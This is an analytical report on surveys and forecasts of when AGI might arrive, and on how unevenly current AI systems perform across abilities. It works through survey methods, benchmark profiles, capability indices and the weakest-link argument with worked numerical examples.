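The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs to estimate the probability that person would give for every other year. They use a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. They then average the curves year by year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

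Suppose there are only two respondents, Ada and Ben, who give these answers:

| Chance that HLMI exists | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Ben | 13% | 24% | 50% |
| Average | 31% | 50% | 73% |

Ada's answers fit a curve in which HLMI, if it has not yet arrived, has about a 7% chance of arriving each year. For Ben's answers, the yearly chance is about 1.4%. Ada's median is 10 years away and Ben's is 50. The average of their curves reaches 50% after about 20 years, earlier than the 30-year average of their medians, because Ada's curve supplies most of the probability in the first two decades.

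Averaging probabilities also limits how far one sceptic can shift the result. If Ben's median were 500 years away instead of 50, the midpoint of the two medians would jump from 30 years to 255, but the averaged curve would reach 50% after about 42 years. Averaging years gives extreme answers more influence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, where respondents could enter any year up to 5000, the mean answer for a 50% chance was 2081, compared with a median of 2040.

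The method also has drawbacks. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that there is a 20% chance HLMI never arrives. The most distant dates also depend heavily on the choice of curve. The longest fixed interval in the 2019 wording was 50 years, but a forecast of FAOL in 2098 lies 74 years beyond the survey that produced it. If a person gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, any later probabilities come from the curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

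The final figure comes from the average curve, and few researchers may actually expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in or near 2042. The 2023 average gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance only by 2047. That spread reflects both each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people, neither of which is visible in the headline year.

### How large are the distortions?

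People give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked for a year or for a probability, although someone with settled beliefs should answer both consistently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, estimates that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts uses both versions of the question and pools the answers, which balances the effect but can't show which version comes closer to what people believe.

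The gap between answers about tasks (HLMI) and answers about occupations (FAOL) is much larger, at 77 years in 2016, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues suggest that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey asked when every occupation would become *automatable*, whether or not anyone automated it. AI Impacts conceded in 2022 that its headline HLMI date was biased because it left out the answers about FAOL.

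A small change in the share of tasks that AI must be able to automate can greatly change the forecast. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected even odds of AI that could automate 90% of human tasks in 25 years, and 99% in 50.

It is harder to measure how researchers who reply differ from those who don't. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, larger mailings usually get lower response rates, and another recent survey of AI researchers got only 4%. The group pays respondents and keeps its invitation vague so that it doesn't especially attract people with strong views about AI risk. Nearly everyone who started answering the 2023 survey finished it.

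The group also compared those who replied with those who didn't. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, but those who did expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the date closer. Better coverage of the leading AI companies would probably do the same. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few of their researchers, because the companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. The group's most reassuring test removes everyone who has thought even moderately about the social impact of very advanced AI, but the group applied it only to the answers about extinction risk, not to the dates.

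Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference a person attended had a significant effect on every forecast. Those at a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. This matches the ten-year difference that Müller and Bostrom found several years earlier. The choice of whom to invite may therefore affect a survey's results more than who fails to respond.

Finally, the answers in the latest AI Impacts survey are now two years old, and AI Impacts took 21 months to publish them. None of the respondents had seen GPT-6 Astra or anything close to it when they answered. The HLMI date had moved up by five years in the 14 months before December 2024. If it had kept moving at that rate, it would now be around 2033. That isn't a survey result, and the rate may well have changed, but it gives an idea of how out of date 2042 could be.

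### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of the delay by surveying a standing panel about once a month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers about AGI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

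The estimate that the experts' overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057 comes from interpolation. An overall probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%, and 62.5% is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. The institute's summary gives no upper range for the superforecasters. If theirs is as wide as the experts', their probability reaches 50% around 2054.

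This calculation is sensitive to the 80%. With the same views about timing, the experts' overall median would have been about 2053 if they had said 90%, and after 2065 if they had said 60%. A person who gives AGI less than a 50% chance this century has no median before 2100, however soon they expect it to arrive if it does.

A vote of the panel settles the question, so a panelist who believes AGI will arrive in 2035 could still answer 2040 if they expect their colleagues to be slow to admit it. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, describe an error involving this kind of framing in an earlier question, which led the institute to revise its report.

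The panel has also rated the impact it expects AI to have by 2040, on a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for technologies. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is that of a millennium, such as agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating from experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. About three quarters of the panellists stayed within one level of their first answer, though the ratings alone don't show whether they had good reason to hold steady or were slow to update.

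### Metaculus and an autumn poll

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's dates can shift within days of news. On 26 July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the "weakly general" system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "general" one, from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecasts had earlier moved from about 50 years away to about five, even for the version that includes a robotics test.

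Metaculus and the expert panel differ partly because they are forecasting different things. A system could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still fall short of top professionals in dozens of occupations. But Metaculus's general question requires a robot to assemble a model car, while the panel's definition excludes physical work. The institute also recruits its panellists, whereas people answer a Metaculus question about AGI because the subject interests them. In both of the older surveys that compared groups, interest in AGI was associated with earlier predicted dates.

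The website Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent therefore falls near the start of the three-to-five-year group. Only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

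This result isn't good evidence that researchers moved their date from 2042 to 2030 within two years. The sample is small, the definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, and people could take part if they had contributed to a preprint but had no reviewed paper. However, it is the only result in the table below from after Astra's release.

| Who answered | When | Milestone | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
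| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 if it comes this century, about 2057 overall |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047 if it comes this century, about 2054 overall |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "General" AI | 2032 |
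| Authors polled by Cybernews | October 2026 | AGI | 2029–2031 (middle answer) |

Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as separate methods, and argue that the evidence is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates. That is true to some extent, but the methods are not fully independent. A Metaculus user can read the AI Impacts survey before entering a forecast, and a researcher filling in the survey has read the same news about new models as the Metaculus user. If they have all overreacted to ChatGPT, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

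The review is more persuasive on the weaknesses these methods share. No long-range forecast of AGI has reached its target date, so nobody can show that any of these groups makes such forecasts well. Influential forecasting models lack independent validation, and the benchmarks that inform everyone's judgement quickly lose their usefulness. The review also has its own limits. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised, and it treats the 2023 survey as the latest, so it gives 2047 as the main survey date instead of 2042.

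### Why the panels are so far from the company leaders

The researchers and the expert panel gave much later dates than Hassabis did at about the same time, so outdated answers aren't the main reason for the gap. The researchers who gave 2042 answered in December 2024, and a month later Hassabis gave a range centred on early 2029, 13 years earlier. The expert panel answered in April and May 2026, when Hassabis spoke of a "very good chance" by 2031, about 20 years before the panel's date.

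Differences in definition don't explain the gap either, at least for Hassabis. His definition is harder to meet than the panel's, yet he gives the earlier date. The panel's definition also limits AI's cost to five times that of human labour, which might make its date somewhat later, but AI would have to stay extraordinarily expensive for this to explain a 20-year gap.

The definition matters more for Legg's forecast, because minimal AGI is a lower bar than the panel's. But he expects full AGI only three to six years after minimal AGI, whereas the people Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed expected 25 years between automating 90% of tasks and automating 99%. The choice of definition hardly matters if the gap is as short as Legg expects, but it matters a great deal if the gap is as long as those respondents expected. The apparent dispute over definitions is therefore partly a disagreement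 about how hard the last few abilities will be to achieve.

The leaders' early access to new models helps them mainly to predict the next year or two, so it can't by itself move a forecast from 2050 to 2030. The panellists can also be slow to take account of public information. In spring they expected that the best system at the end of 2026 would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person between three and four hours. Before the survey had closed, a new model could already complete three-hour tasks at that reliability.

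The panel's other answers also show that its experts expect progress to continue. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. They expected AGI to take about two decades more.

The remaining source of disagreement is prior belief, meaning the expectations people bring to the evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. Two people can accept every benchmark score published so far and still disagree about what comes next. Someone who has watched AI master a series of supposedly impossible tasks within a few years will tend to expect the same of the rest, while a person thinking about how many occupations there are, and how many odd, undocumented things each involves,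 will expect many tasks to take much longer.

These two kinds of people tend to end up in different jobs. The older surveys suggest that this selection effect accounted for a gap of roughly ten years between AGI enthusiasts and other researchers, and founders of AGI companies are presumably more committed than people who attended a conference. Selection could plausibly explain half or more of the 20-year gap. The panel may still be wrong, because people who stayed away from AGI may have done so for bad reasons, and the researchers' own HLMI date in the AI Impacts series has moved earlier in every round, by 19 years in total.

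## How uneven are the abilities of current systems?

Current AI systems are very uneven by human standards. In one assessment GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. But systems from different companies tend to be strong and weak in the same areas, and developers have fixed several well-known weaknesses since 2023. How uneven a system looks also depends on the definition of "jagged", a word people use for several different things.

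### Where the word comes from

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which describes an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

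Some of the consultants worked through 18 tasks to invent a new shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, from brainstorming to dividing the market into segments. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average on the baseline task improved by 43%, and the rest by 17%.

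The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet was misleading without details from the interviews, and the researchers had designed the task this way so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

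Both jobs look like ordinary consulting, and the researchers called the boundary between what GPT-4 could and couldn't do a "jagged technological frontier". The experiment shows that skilled people can fail to notice when they have crossed it, but not how often this happens at work, because the researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 would fail.

The later phrase "jagged intelligence" applies the idea to the AI itself rather than to people's work. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used it to describe uneven performance across tasks.

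### What "jagged" can mean

Unevenness most commonly means a gap between domains, as when a system knows a lot of law but is poor at spatial puzzles. Researchers can measure this by testing one system in many domains and calculating the spread of its scores. But if a system scores 90% on an easy law exam and 40% on a hard geometry exam, the gap may come mostly from the difference in difficulty. Comparing each score with how well people do on the same test largely solves this problem.

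"Jagged" can also mean that a system answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this kind of unevenness. Suppose two systems each answer ten problems in ten different wordings, and both get 80 of the 100 answers right. The first might get eight problems right in every wording and the other two wrong in every wording, while the second might get every problem right in eight wordings and wrong in two. If a problem counts as solved only when all ten answers are right, the first system scores 80% and the second scores 0%.

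Finally, a system may fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks they find hard. To measure this, researchers can rank tasks by the share of people who succeed at them and by how often the system succeeds, then compare the two rankings. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 304 language models in Chinese and found that 18% of them, including some fairly large ones, failed basic tasks such as the stroke order of characters.

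Hassabis's example of systems that do gold-medal mathematics but make elementary mistakes combines two of these meanings. The systems fail at problems that people find easier than the ones they solve, and he said the mistakes appear when a question is worded a certain way.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

Hendrycks and colleagues designed the assessment that gave GPT-5 both full marks and zero. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this classification of human abilities from more than a century of test results by finding which tests people tend to do well or badly on together.

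| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4's zeros had different causes. It scored zero for vision and hearing because the version tested couldn't take in images or sound. Its zero for on-the-spot reasoning reflected a weakness in deduction, finding patterns, understanding what other people know, and planning.

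GPT-5 still scores zero on only one ability, long-term memory storage, which includes recalling yesterday's conversation or applying a user's correction next week without a reminder. It also scored zero on parts of other abilities. It earned none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, although it recalls many facts correctly and scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. It also earned no points for visual reasoning (which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes), for scanning a complicated picture, or for a card-sorting test in which the player is told only "right" or "wrong" and must work out the rule.

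GPT-5's scores are more uneven than GPT-4's in absolute terms, but less uneven relative to the average score. The standard deviation of the ten scores, a measure of their spread, rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points. The average more than doubled, so the standard deviation fell from about 99% of the average to 55%. Fang and colleagues use a version of the relative measure for single models, adding a small constant to the average so that very weak models don't get extremely high values.

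The total also depends on how far a strength is allowed to make up for a weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that with equal weights, a system scoring 90% on speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything it learns. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together so that one very low score pulls down the result. For long-term memory retrieval, GPT-5 scores 67% for fluency and zero for avoiding invented facts, which gives a weighted ordinary average of 40% but a weighted geometric mean of 0.3%.

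A geometric mean is reasonable for a job that needs every ability at once, but it is a poor way to track progress. The unadjusted geometric mean of the ten scores in the table is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it hides the improvement from 27 to 57.

Using a theory of human abilities to divide up the test is also a problem. Psychologists grouped these abilities by how people's scores vary, and a language model's abilities need not group the same way.

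### A profile for the workplace

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues compare an AI system to a high jumper, whose 85% success rate means little unless you know how high the bar was. So they collected nearly 20,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question demands of each of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5.

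They dropped two abilities because the two raters disagreed about them, and merged the remaining 16 into eight because hard questions tend to require many abilities at once. They then used a statistical model to estimate each system's level in each ability from its right and wrong answers.

For each ability, the model subtracts the question's demand from the system's level to get a margin. Suppose a system has level 4 in language and level 2 in planning, and a question demands 2 and 3. The margins are +2 and −1. A simple average would be +0.5, letting good language make up for poor planning. Prunty and colleagues instead use a rule that gives more weight to the weakest margin. It produces about −0.4, so the system will fail more often than it succeeds. They chose this rule because it recovered the known abilities of simulated systems well, but they leave open whether real tasks work this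 way.

| Ability | Average estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and meanings) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (actions and tools) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
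| Object permanence (things persist when out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The estimated levels look extremely uneven, but the accuracies in the last column are fairly similar. Accuracy on questions that need planning was less than two points lower than on those that need semantic memory. This is because most questions need nearly all of these abilities (94% need some planning), so the same answers count in several rows. The model separates the abilities based on which questions the systems failed, and the three weakest abilities were the hardest to separate from the others. The researchers also don't claim that level 3 in planning is as demanding as level 3 in language, so comparisons between rows can mislead.

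Comparing systems on the same ability is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six systems profiled, scored 4.25 in action planning. The next best scored 2.37, and the other four averaged about 1.3. By early 2026, then, one developer had already greatly reduced the weakness in planning, at least on short benchmark questions. Object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained weak even in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other systems were mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, so the averages probably understate what the best systems could do by August.

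Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires. Planning, language and several kinds of memory were among the most important for nearly every activity. A gap in planning therefore matters more at work than an equal gap in, say, navigation.

### Do abilities rise together?

All six systems had profiles of much the same shape, although they came from two companies and differed in overall level. If that is generally true, a system that is better at one thing will usually be better at the others too. Fang and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They calculated an anisotropy index (anisotropy means unevenness in different directions) from the correlations between models' scores in 22 areas:

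anisotropy index = 1 − average correlation between pairs of areas

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Three invented models show how the index works.

| Model | Language | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 70 |

Language and mathematics both rise in equal steps from A to C, so their correlation is 1. Tool use drops from A to B and returns to its starting level at C, so its correlation with each of the others is 0. The average of 1, 0 and 0 is 0.33, and the index is 0.67.

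The index was 0.74 for the real models, which means an average correlation of only 0.26. Fang and colleagues conclude that doing well in one area is a poor guide to doing well in another.

Their other results suggest a closer link between abilities. They ranked all 304 models three times, with weights favouring language, professional knowledge or reasoning, and measured how far each model moved between rankings. The average move was 11.4 places, which they call severe instability, but that is less than 4% of the list. Moves of that size can still matter near the top, where Gemini 3 Pro fell from 1st to 12th.

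The spread of the scores also fits poorly with a correlation of 0.26. Among commercial models, the standard deviations in the seven broad domains ranged from about 8 to 11 points, and the standard deviation of the overall score, which matches a plain average of the seven, was 7.6. Averaging weakly related scores cancels out many of the highs and lows, so a correlation of 0.26 would have produced an overall spread of only about 5.6 points. A spread of 7.6 requires an average correlation of around 0.6. The 22 areas are narrower than the seven domains and may well be less closely related, but the 0.74 shouldn't carry much weight by itself. (The preprint has other loose ends. It reports 207,843 test questions, but the rows of its own table add up to 175,971.)

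### One number for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI, depends on benchmark scores rising together. It treats each score as the result of one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that make the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

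Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 130, another has 150, and both have a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If another model has taken only the harder test and scored 50%, its capability is 150, and the formula predicts 88% on the easier test. This lets Epoch compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. It wouldn't work if a model's score on one benchmark were little help in predicting its score on another.

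But the ECI hides much of what people mean by "jagged". If every model is bad at spatial puzzles, the formula assigns the spatial benchmark a high difficulty and then correctly predicts the low scores. Scores will depart from the prediction only when a model is unusually good or bad at spatial puzzles for its level.

### How both findings can be true

Abilities look less related in a group of similar models than in a group that also includes much weaker ones. For example, we can add two weak models to the three invented ones above. The new models score 20 and 10 in language, 10 and 0 in mathematics, and 10 and 0 in tool use. The average correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.92, and the anisotropy index falls from 0.67 to 0.08, even though models A, B and C are exactly as uneven as before. An index covering several years of AI progress includes many weak models, so we should expect high correlations.

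For *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), Lv, Chen and colleagues tested how well nine leading models from 2025 recognised and reasoned about emotions, and had judges compare the models' replies in emotional conversations. In Chinese, GPT-5 came second on the test questions but last in conversation, where it tended to offer lists of solutions to people who wanted sympathy. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two sets of Chinese scores works out at about −0.25, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with so few models. Adding a handful of chatbots from 2020 would probably have made the correlation positive, because they would presumably have done badly at both tasks and widened the narrow range of ability.

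A narrow range only partly explains Fang and colleagues' result, because their sample ran from small models to very large ones. Specialised training also weakens the link between areas. Models built as agents averaged 74.8 on tool use, compared with 62.4 for general commercial models, mainly because developers had trained the agent models on the format the test required.

Abilities can also rise together while the gap between them stays the same. If the invented models had scored 20, 30 and 40 for tool use, every correlation would be 1 and the anisotropy index would be zero, but each model would be 40 points worse at tool use than at language. So benchmarks can be highly correlated even when systems are very jagged, as long as the systems are jagged in the same way. The six workplace profiles fit this description fairly well.

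Gans's model gives one reason why an AI system can feel less reliable in use than its average score suggests, and why that gap might persist as systems improve. In the model, the things a system knows are the pylons of a bridge, and the longer the span between two pylons, the more likely the system is to be wrong in the middle of it. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the 8-metre spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the person still spends 80% of the walk on the longer spans.

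That result depends on where the new pylons go. If both went in the 8-metre span, the bridge would have one span of 2 metres and three of about 2.7, and most of the unevenness would disappear. Developers can do something similar by training a system on its known weaknesses, but they can't do this for weaknesses that nobody has found.

### Which weak spots have closed?

The table shows how some of the best-known weaknesses have changed. It lists the points that Hendrycks and colleagues awarded and, where available, a later result for GPT-6 Astra.

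| Weak spot | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters within words | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Closed by October 2025 |
| Understanding what other people know | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Closed on this test by October 2025 |
| Short planning puzzles | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Closed by October 2025 |
| Inferring unstated rules from feedback | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | Much improved: Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 |
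| Visual reasoning, such as rotating shapes | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Open when last scored |
| Avoiding invented facts | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Open when last scored |
| Storing new memories | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Open: what Astra learns is lost when a session ends |

Some of the closed entries may be less secure than they look. Prunty and colleagues note that psychologists' tests, or close copies of them, have probably appeared in the models' training data. A model can then pass a test of reasoning about what other people know by recognising the puzzle. The planning puzzles are also small. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights, which is weak evidence of how a model would handle jobs that take a person days or weeks.

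ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence that systems have improved at inferring rules, because its environments are unfamiliar. But GPT-5 failed a different test, which involved sorting cards, so the two results can't be compared directly to measure progress.

In Hassabis's example, nobody now disputes that AI can do mathematics at gold-medal level, but the elementary mistakes are harder to assess. GPT-5 already had full marks in arithmetic, algebra and geometry when he made the remark in February 2026, and even GPT-4 had full marks in arithmetic, including everyday word problems. If leading systems still make elementary mistakes, the cause is probably sensitivity to wording rather than a lack of elementary mathematics. High scores on hard problems don't rule this out, because standard benchmarks usually word each problem only one way. A proper test would be to write each of a few hundred school problems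 in ten ways, without changing the answer, and count how many Astra or a newer model sometimes gets wrong. A strong score on that test would refute his example much more directly than another medal would.

Weaknesses can also return in newer versions. Astra was better than its predecessor overall but worse at some kinds of work, such as customer support. Improving a system for one kind of work may make it worse at another, and users may not notice until it fails at a task the previous version handled well.

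## Does unevenness mean that AGI is further off?

If a definition of AGI requires every human ability, AGI arrives only when the last of them does, so a single lasting weakness could delay it by decades. How long today's weaknesses last depends on their causes. Developers could remove some within months by training models on the right tasks, while others may need a method that nobody has invented.

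### What causes the unevenness?

The usual explanation is that developers train models hardest on tasks with answers a computer can check. A language model first learns from a huge body of text (pretraining). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) describes reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers as the major new training stage of that year. He adds, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that practice on maths and code puzzles led models to develop their own problem-solving strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

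Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that this kind of practice requires a model to be able to start again from the beginning, make many attempts efficiently, and get a score for each one from an automatic process. Programming meets all three conditions, because a computer can run the code against a set of tests in seconds. Corporate strategy meets none of them, because a company can't go back to January and try a different plan, and even after five years people may disagree about whether the plan worked.

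Developers can replace the automatic check with a second model that judges the answers, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes how easily such judges make mistakes. Irrelevant cues such as an answer's length can affect their scores, and a single token (a word or part of one) can fool some of them. The paper's remedy is a judge whose scores match the probability that an answer is correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. If methods like this work, developers could train models on proofs and open-ended questions much as they now train them on arithmetic.

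Checkability can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5 scored zero on mentally rotating shapes and on working out the hidden rule in a card-sorting test, and both tests have right answers that a computer could mark. In an April 2026 post that traeai reproduces, Karpathy says that potential revenue also determines which tasks the labs put into reinforcement learning. That could explain why one system can restructure a 100,000-line code base but also advise someone to walk to the car wash to wash their car, since advice about getting to a car wash would earn a lab little or nothing. If he is right, a lab could close many of the remaining gaps fairly quickly once it had a reason to.

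The training data are uneven too. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach repeats Karpathy's example of the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that training data shape abilities. Languages are a similar case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites experiments in which models drifted back to reasoning in their dominant language during reinforcement learning. In one experiment with small models, rewarding only correct answers reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy.

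Developers also freeze a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. This explains why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but it has little to do with why a model gets a reworded sum wrong. Developers can't simply leave training on, because new training can overwrite what a network learned earlier. Researchers demonstrated this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

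### Does strength in one area cost strength in another?

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a theory of why training makes abilities uneven and why evening them out might be expensive. Each step of training changes the weights slightly, and the change affects some abilities more than others. They define each ability's share of the training as

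share of ability i = push on ability i / total push on all abilities

If total training is fixed, a larger share for mathematics leaves less for everything else. With 100 units of training, raising mathematics from 60 to 80 cuts the rest from 40 to 20. Shu and Wei allow an exception for abilities that draw on the same underlying skills. If practicing mathematics also improves planning, both can improve together.

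This is only a theory, and Shu and Wei report no experiments. They do make testable predictions, for example that an early concentration of training on a few abilities will predict later unevenness better than model size does. Their trade-off assumes a fixed amount of training, but developers have kept increasing theirs. The trade-off also lowers only the minimum gain that the theory guarantees to the neglected abilities, and their actual gain may be well above that minimum.

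Their other main theorem, that concentrated training must produce uneven gains, has a flaw in its proof. The proof establishes a minimum gain for each ability, based on how much training it gets, and wrongly concludes that unequal training must lead to unequal gains. Their assumptions allow mathematics to gain one point per unit of training and planning to gain two. In that case, two units of training in mathematics and one in planning would raise both abilities equally, by two points.

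The language experiment is a small piece of evidence that the trade-off can be mild in practice, since fixing the neglected ability did not reduce accuracy. Shu and Wei suggest that some gaps persist because they are neglected in training, not because they are impossible to close. Such gaps are a fairly weak reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

### The weakest-link argument

Suppose AGI requires five abilities that current systems lack, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all five by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a single advance would bring all five at once, the chance is 50%.

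The truth is probably somewhere between these, because more computing power and better algorithms help with many abilities at once. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each ability has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each ability is still 50% likely overall, but the chance of having all five is 16%.

The table shows how these chances change if AGI requires most of the abilities and not all of them.

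| What AGI requires | Independent arrivals | Fast or slow progress | All arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five abilities | 3% | 16% | 50% |
| At least four | 19% | 37% | 50% |
| At least three | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The number of abilities required can also move the date by years. If the five abilities are independent and each has about a 16% chance of arriving in any given year from 2027 until it does, the chance of AGI reaches 50% by the end of 2030 if any three are required, 2033 if any four are, and 2038 if all five are. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give dates eight years apart if one requires every ability, as Hassabis does, and the other requires only three.

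The evidence is mixed on which column is right. Models that are better at one thing are usually better at others, which suggests that many abilities have common causes. But GPT-5 reached full marks in mathematics while its score for storing memories stayed at zero, so the abilities don't all arrive together. Even if they have common causes, the chance of having all five can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one. If continual learning has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, an AGI that requires it has at most a 10% chance of arriving by then.

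Powerful AI could still arrive before AGI. The other abilities will probably keep improving while the last one catches up, so the first system to meet Hassabis's definition would be far better than people at many things. By then, systems that don't meet his definition could already have changed the economy.

### Could AI research fill the gaps?

The main reply to the weakest-link argument is that an AI system doesn't need every ability to be good at AI research. If strength in coding and mathematics is enough to speed up that research greatly, the research could then produce the missing abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes this case to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects limitations such as models' inefficient learning from data to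 "melt away relatively quickly" after that. If he is right, the missing abilities would arrive close together, as in the last column of the table.

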